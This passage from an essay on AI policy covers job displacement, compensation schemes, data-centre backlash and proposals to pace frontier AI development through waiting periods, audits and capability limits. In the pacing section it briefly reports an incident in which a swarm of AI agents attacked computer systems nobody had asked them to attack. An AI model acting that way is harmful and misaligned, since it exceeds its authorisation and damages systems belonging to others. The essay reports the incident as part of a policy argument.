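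Assistance may also have affected votes. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) found that jobs lost to foreign competition cost President Bush more support in 2004 than jobs lost for other reasons. The penalty was smaller where the Labor Department had approved more of the affected workers for help. The study covers only one election, and places with high approval rates may have differed in other ways.

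Trade assistance did not cover a clerk who lost a job to software, however similar the loss. A similar programme for AI would be hard to run because officials would have to decide whether AI or a weak market had caused each layoff, and firms already misreport this. In The Ideas Letter, Shapiro suggests avoiding the problem with support that expands automatically when displacement rises, whatever the cause and without a new vote each time.

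### Does social spending calm politics?

The clearest evidence comes from Britain, where the government began cutting welfare in 2010. The cuts cost the average working-age adult about £914 a year in Blackpool and £177 in the City of London. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Thiemo Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more in the places that lost more. Fetzer also followed individuals, including social housing tenants who lost benefits because they had a spare bedroom, and found a similar shift towards the party.

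Fetzer concludes that without the cuts, Remain could have won the 2016 referendum. Leave won by less than four points, so a moderate effect would have been enough to change the result. His account also helps explain the timing. Low-paid workers had been losing ground for years before 2010, but benefits had made up for part of the loss. The government then cut those benefits, much as Brüning did in Germany.

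It is harder to show that extra spending wins people back. Jane Gingrich's *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019) compared countries and found that people in jobs that computers could easily do were more likely to vote for right-wing populists. It found little sign that more generous social spending changed this. A 2016 study of European Parliament elections by Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas was more encouraging, finding that unemployment raised the far-right vote only where unemployment benefits or protections against dismissal were weak.

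The studies concern different people. Benefits matter most to people who have lost their jobs, but many people in Gingrich's study were still working and may have feared losing their standing. Jacobs's survey of what people value in work suggests that cash does not replace standing. The safest conclusion is that cutting support during an economic shock is politically dangerous, while adding it helps some people and leaves others as angry as before.

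### Proposals to share the gains from AI

Compensation is affordable if the gains are as large as the technology's promoters expect. In the invented country with 50 million workers, AI brought a gross gain of $50 billion a year, while one million people lost $15,000 each. A $15 billion tax on the gain could cover their whole loss and leave the other 49 million people about $700 a year better off. Wage insurance that covered half the loss would cost $7.5 billion. If the government instead divided the $50 billion equally, everyone would get $1,000, and the people who had lost work would still be $14,000 short. Full compensation would also give people less reason to take a new job, because they would be guaranteed their old salary, and these figures don't include that effect.

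Anthropic's economic proposals of June 2026 include capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and a similar tax on privately held land, with the proceeds going to every adult. Companies together worth $10 trillion would yield $250 billion a year, or a little under $1,000 for each American adult. Payment in shares would dilute the owners without taking cash that a company might spend on data centres, so the tax would do little direct harm to a country's lead in AI.

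Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. A dividend of that size makes people feel like owners, which may be politically valuable, but it does little for someone who has lost a career.

Other proposals would change how firms use AI. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the US taxed labour at more than 25%, while its tax on equipment and software had fallen to about 5%. A firm may replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive, just to pay less tax. Narrowing the gap would discourage these replacements but not those that raise productivity. Senator Sanders's staff went further in October 2025, proposing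 a tax on robots and a 32-hour week without loss of pay.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) urges governments to test such policies before the job losses arrive, for fiscal as well as political reasons. If AI raises unemployment, income-tax revenue will fall just as more people need public services. A government that waits would have to introduce new taxes on AI companies during a crisis.

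Companies could avoid such taxes by moving their profits abroad, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset have a strong incentive to attract them. Shapiro suggests letting companies sell in a large market only if they pay tax there. The United States is better placed than most countries to do this, because it has both the companies and many of their customers. It could also tax the companies' American shareholders, who cannot move as easily as profits.

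### Protection can win votes without saving jobs

Tariffs are the best-studied form of protection. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson, is the main evidence that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 won votes without bringing back factory jobs. They measured how much each place stood to gain from American tariffs, lose from other countries' retaliation and receive in farm subsidies. The American tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the industries they protected. Retaliation clearly reduced employment, mainly in farming, and the subsidies offset only part of the harm.

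People in the protected places nevertheless became less likely to call themselves Democrats and more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Autor and colleagues think this fits an expressive view of politics, in which people vote to show whose side they are on as well as to gain something. Voters may also have expected the jobs to come later. By the 2020 election the tariffs were only about two years old, and the pandemic had made their effects hard to see.

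Restrictions on data centres, like tariffs, are visible, easy to announce and aimed at a clear culprit. But a town that blocks a data centre does keep out the noise and the demand for water and power, so a moratorium works if those local effects are what people object to.

A county that refuses to host data centers does not protect its residents' jobs from AI, because a local insurance office can replace its clerks with AI that runs on computers a thousand miles away. Voters might still reward the politicians who block data centers, as they did with tariffs. The country would then lose some computing power and still have the job losses.

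The Tony Blair Institute warns of such an outcome by comparing AI with nuclear power. It says public anxiety after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, reinforced by hasty political decisions, contributed to decades of stagnation. The comparison is useful but puts too much of the blame on public fear. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed. France kept most of its reactors running after Chernobyl. The institute also has an interest in promoting AI, since one of its largest donors is Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle builds data centres.

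Restricting how employers use AI would protect jobs more directly. A government could require human staff for certain decisions in hospitals, schools or courts, as Shapiro suggests. This could slow diffusion, which Ding considers the main source of national power, although hospitals and courts are a small part of what AI could change. If the rule expired unless lawmakers renewed it, they would be less likely to keep a useless protection to win votes.

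### Proposals to slow the frontier

The companies' proposals to slow AI aim mainly at safety. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei took up the idea in September. He was alarmed that AI was speeding up its own development, and by what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

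Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter article by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, fills in the details:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess each frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, without waiting for a public release.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or testers they license, could block a release or stop a training run.
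- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside the laboratories with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.
- **Pacing by capability.** An agency could hold back models that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

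Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Staff used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. According to the report, the 14-day wait is short partly because of pressure from investors, who had just bought the company's shares on the stock market.

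Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses a 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. Häggström, a mathematical statistician who wants development to stop, assumes for argument's sake that reaching the dangerous level takes six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei wants, but only if all progress stopped during each wait.

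Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose another kind of limit, under which laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards work before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said in a statement that the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards and human abilities grew (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Parekh points out that OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

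OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily manipulate the score and that it misses much of what makes models capable. Rivals need to trust the measure used to set a limit, and the two companies that most want limits have not agreed on one.

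So far, the companies have made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since told the companies to hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported.

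### How much delay can a lead absorb?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, a rule that Bauschard quotes and questions. A waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because researchers keep working during it. The AI safety organisation METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. If researchers lost all that help during the wait, they would still work at about half speed, so a 90-day wait would delay progress by about 45 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because they could keep using the previous model.

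| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Most progress lost per model | Two new models a year | Four new models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days |

The American lead is about 93 days by Raschka's measure and around six months according to most Western experts. Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up little of that lead. A 90-day wait for each of four new models a year could use up all of it within a year if the lead did not grow back.

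A lead lost to a delay might grow back. If Parrack is right that an American laboratory can do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, it could stand idle for more than 170 days a year without losing any of its lead. But the gap has not widened as that estimate implies, perhaps because Chinese laboratories copy American models. *America First*, a newsletter essay from 2026, considers the possibility that, because of this copying, slowing American models alone would slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. The lead would shrink as Chinese companies caught up with the last American model, but they would then have less to copy and would have to make the next advance themselves, and nobody knows how quickly they could.

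Rules that require tests and audits take up resources as well as time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase is worth the same, the cost in time of losing a share *s* of compute is:

delay = (12 to 24 months) × log₁₀(1 / (1 − s))

Safety work that took 10% of a company's compute would set it back once by 17 to 33 days, and the delay would grow only if the share did. The 180-day national halt to compute growth would leave the country with about 64% of the compute it would otherwise have had, which by the same formula would set it back by two to five months. A national moratorium on data centres would therefore cause a much longer delay than testing. The formula is only a rough guide, since actual leads have been shorter than one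 would expect from the compute gap.

A huge lead could also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Slowing down could reduce that danger if China could see that the Americans had slowed.

### Safety or regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's leaders use rules to keep out competitors. He argues that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but small companies that adapt many models for business customers cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Compliance costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a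 company that earned $20 billion and 40% at one that earned $50 million.

The objection is strong against rules that cover every model, but weaker against rules that cover only frontier models, because few small companies train them. VandeHei and Allen answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Exempting small models leaves a gap in safety, but including them makes Sacks's complaint fair.

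Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The leader benefits if every company has to hold its position. But Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, as Parekh explains, whereas companies that seek rules for their own convenience usually want one national standard that overrides state law. The power to block a company's training run would also affect the leader first. Whether a rule is good doesn't depend on the motive of the company proposing it, and an independent agency could write the thresholds without relying on Anthropic's word.

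The politics are unpromising. VandeHei and Allen report that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after the September essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

Pacing AI development would answer a common complaint, since nearly two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute, so developers could keep building the data centres that people have voted against. A 90-day wait would also not save the job of a clerk whose employer can already do the work with last year's model. Pacing may prevent a catastrophe that would turn the whole country against AI, but a government gets little credit for a disaster that does not happen.

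### A grand bargain, or better institutions?

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) propose a deal between the AI industry and the government. Buchanan and Collins both worked on AI in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises Anthropic. The government would supply what companies cannot get alone: faster permits for power plants and transmission lines, visas for foreign researchers, and protection against spies. Companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and work with officials on safety tests.

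They make a good case for each part. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. A Georgetown University study found that 70% of top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. The two authors expect companies to build in the Gulf states if they can't get power at home, which would let a foreign government switch off American AI.

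Their model is the nineteenth-century American railway. Private companies built it, while the government provided laws and permits and imposed safety rules on brakes and couplings. But indebted farmers had no part in that bargain, and the railways' freight rates drove them into the People's Party. The federal government began to regulate those rates in 1887 under public pressure.

Workers and host communities have little part in this bargain. Buchanan and Collins say that companies, not citizens, should pay for the new power supply. They accept that mass automation might require large spending on retraining, but they treat it as a problem for officials to solve when it comes. They also count slow state and local procedures among the obstacles to building. Since they wrote, voters have rejected data centres almost everywhere they have had the chance, and speeding up permits over those voters'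 objections would probably make the backlash worse. Adding the public as a third party, with cheaper electricity or a share of the profits, would cost the companies money but might get more built.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the timing of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks, such as mathematics and code, and its performance on open-ended work. They want governments to reform institutions, and regard resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from AI, as the most neglected defence.

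If they are right, a few months' delay at the frontier would do little harm to the economy, because most firms have yet to absorb the models they already have. It would also do little for workers, whose fate depends on how employers, schools and public agencies adapt. The main benefits of the grand bargain, more power and more compute, would matter less than the proposal assumes.

The disagreement is partly about whether AI will change AI research faster than it changes other work. Code is easy to check, and AI laboratories have few of the habits that slow change in a hospital or a ministry. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. AI capabilities could therefore advance quickly inside a few companies while most offices changed slowly. That would be a reason to limit the pace of frontier development for the sake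 of security, while reforming institutions for the sake of jobs.

Reform is politically difficult partly because voters may not notice it. The Tony Blair Institute recommends starting with small AI services that improve people's ordinary dealings with the state, then using the trust this earns to attempt larger changes. That order is sensible, but small improvements such as faster tax refunds are unlikely to impress people who have just lost their jobs.

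### Has Europe given up influence for stability?

Shapiro cites Europe, as people often do, as a warning about the downsides of protection. The European Union has had a law regulating AI in force since August 2024, and its €142.7 billion fund for 2021 to 2027 pays for retraining and other help for workers. It has no company to match the American leaders. *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, estimates that about 70% of the most important AI models since 2017 were American.

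Europe is less stable than this suggests. The radical right came first in Italy in 2022, won about a third of the vote in the first round of the French parliamentary election in 2024, and took nearly 21% in Germany in 2025. Generous welfare states have not prevented the first two levels of instability. They may have made the reaction milder, as Fetzer's study implies, but comparing Europe with the United States cannot prove this because the two differ in so many ways.

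It is also unclear whether protection caused the loss of influence. Europe was behind in software and cloud computing long before it regulated AI. Draghi blames divided national markets, a shortage of risk capital and burdensome rules, and he wants to keep Europe's social protections while raising investment. The European Commission itself thought its AI law was too burdensome, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the strictest requirements by up to 16 months.

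Denmark is the best evidence that a country can protect people and still adopt technology quickly. Eurostat reported that 42% of Danish firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, about twice the EU average. Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily, while the state pays generous benefits and finances retraining. German law instead protects existing jobs, which Leicht thinks slowed the move to electric cars.

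Denmark does not try to build frontier models, and its firms can pay to use American ones. It spends nearly 2% of its economic output on retraining and other help for people looking for work, while the United States spends about 0.1%. Matching the Danish share would cost the United States nearly $600 billion a year, almost as much as the four largest American technology companies plan to invest in 2026.
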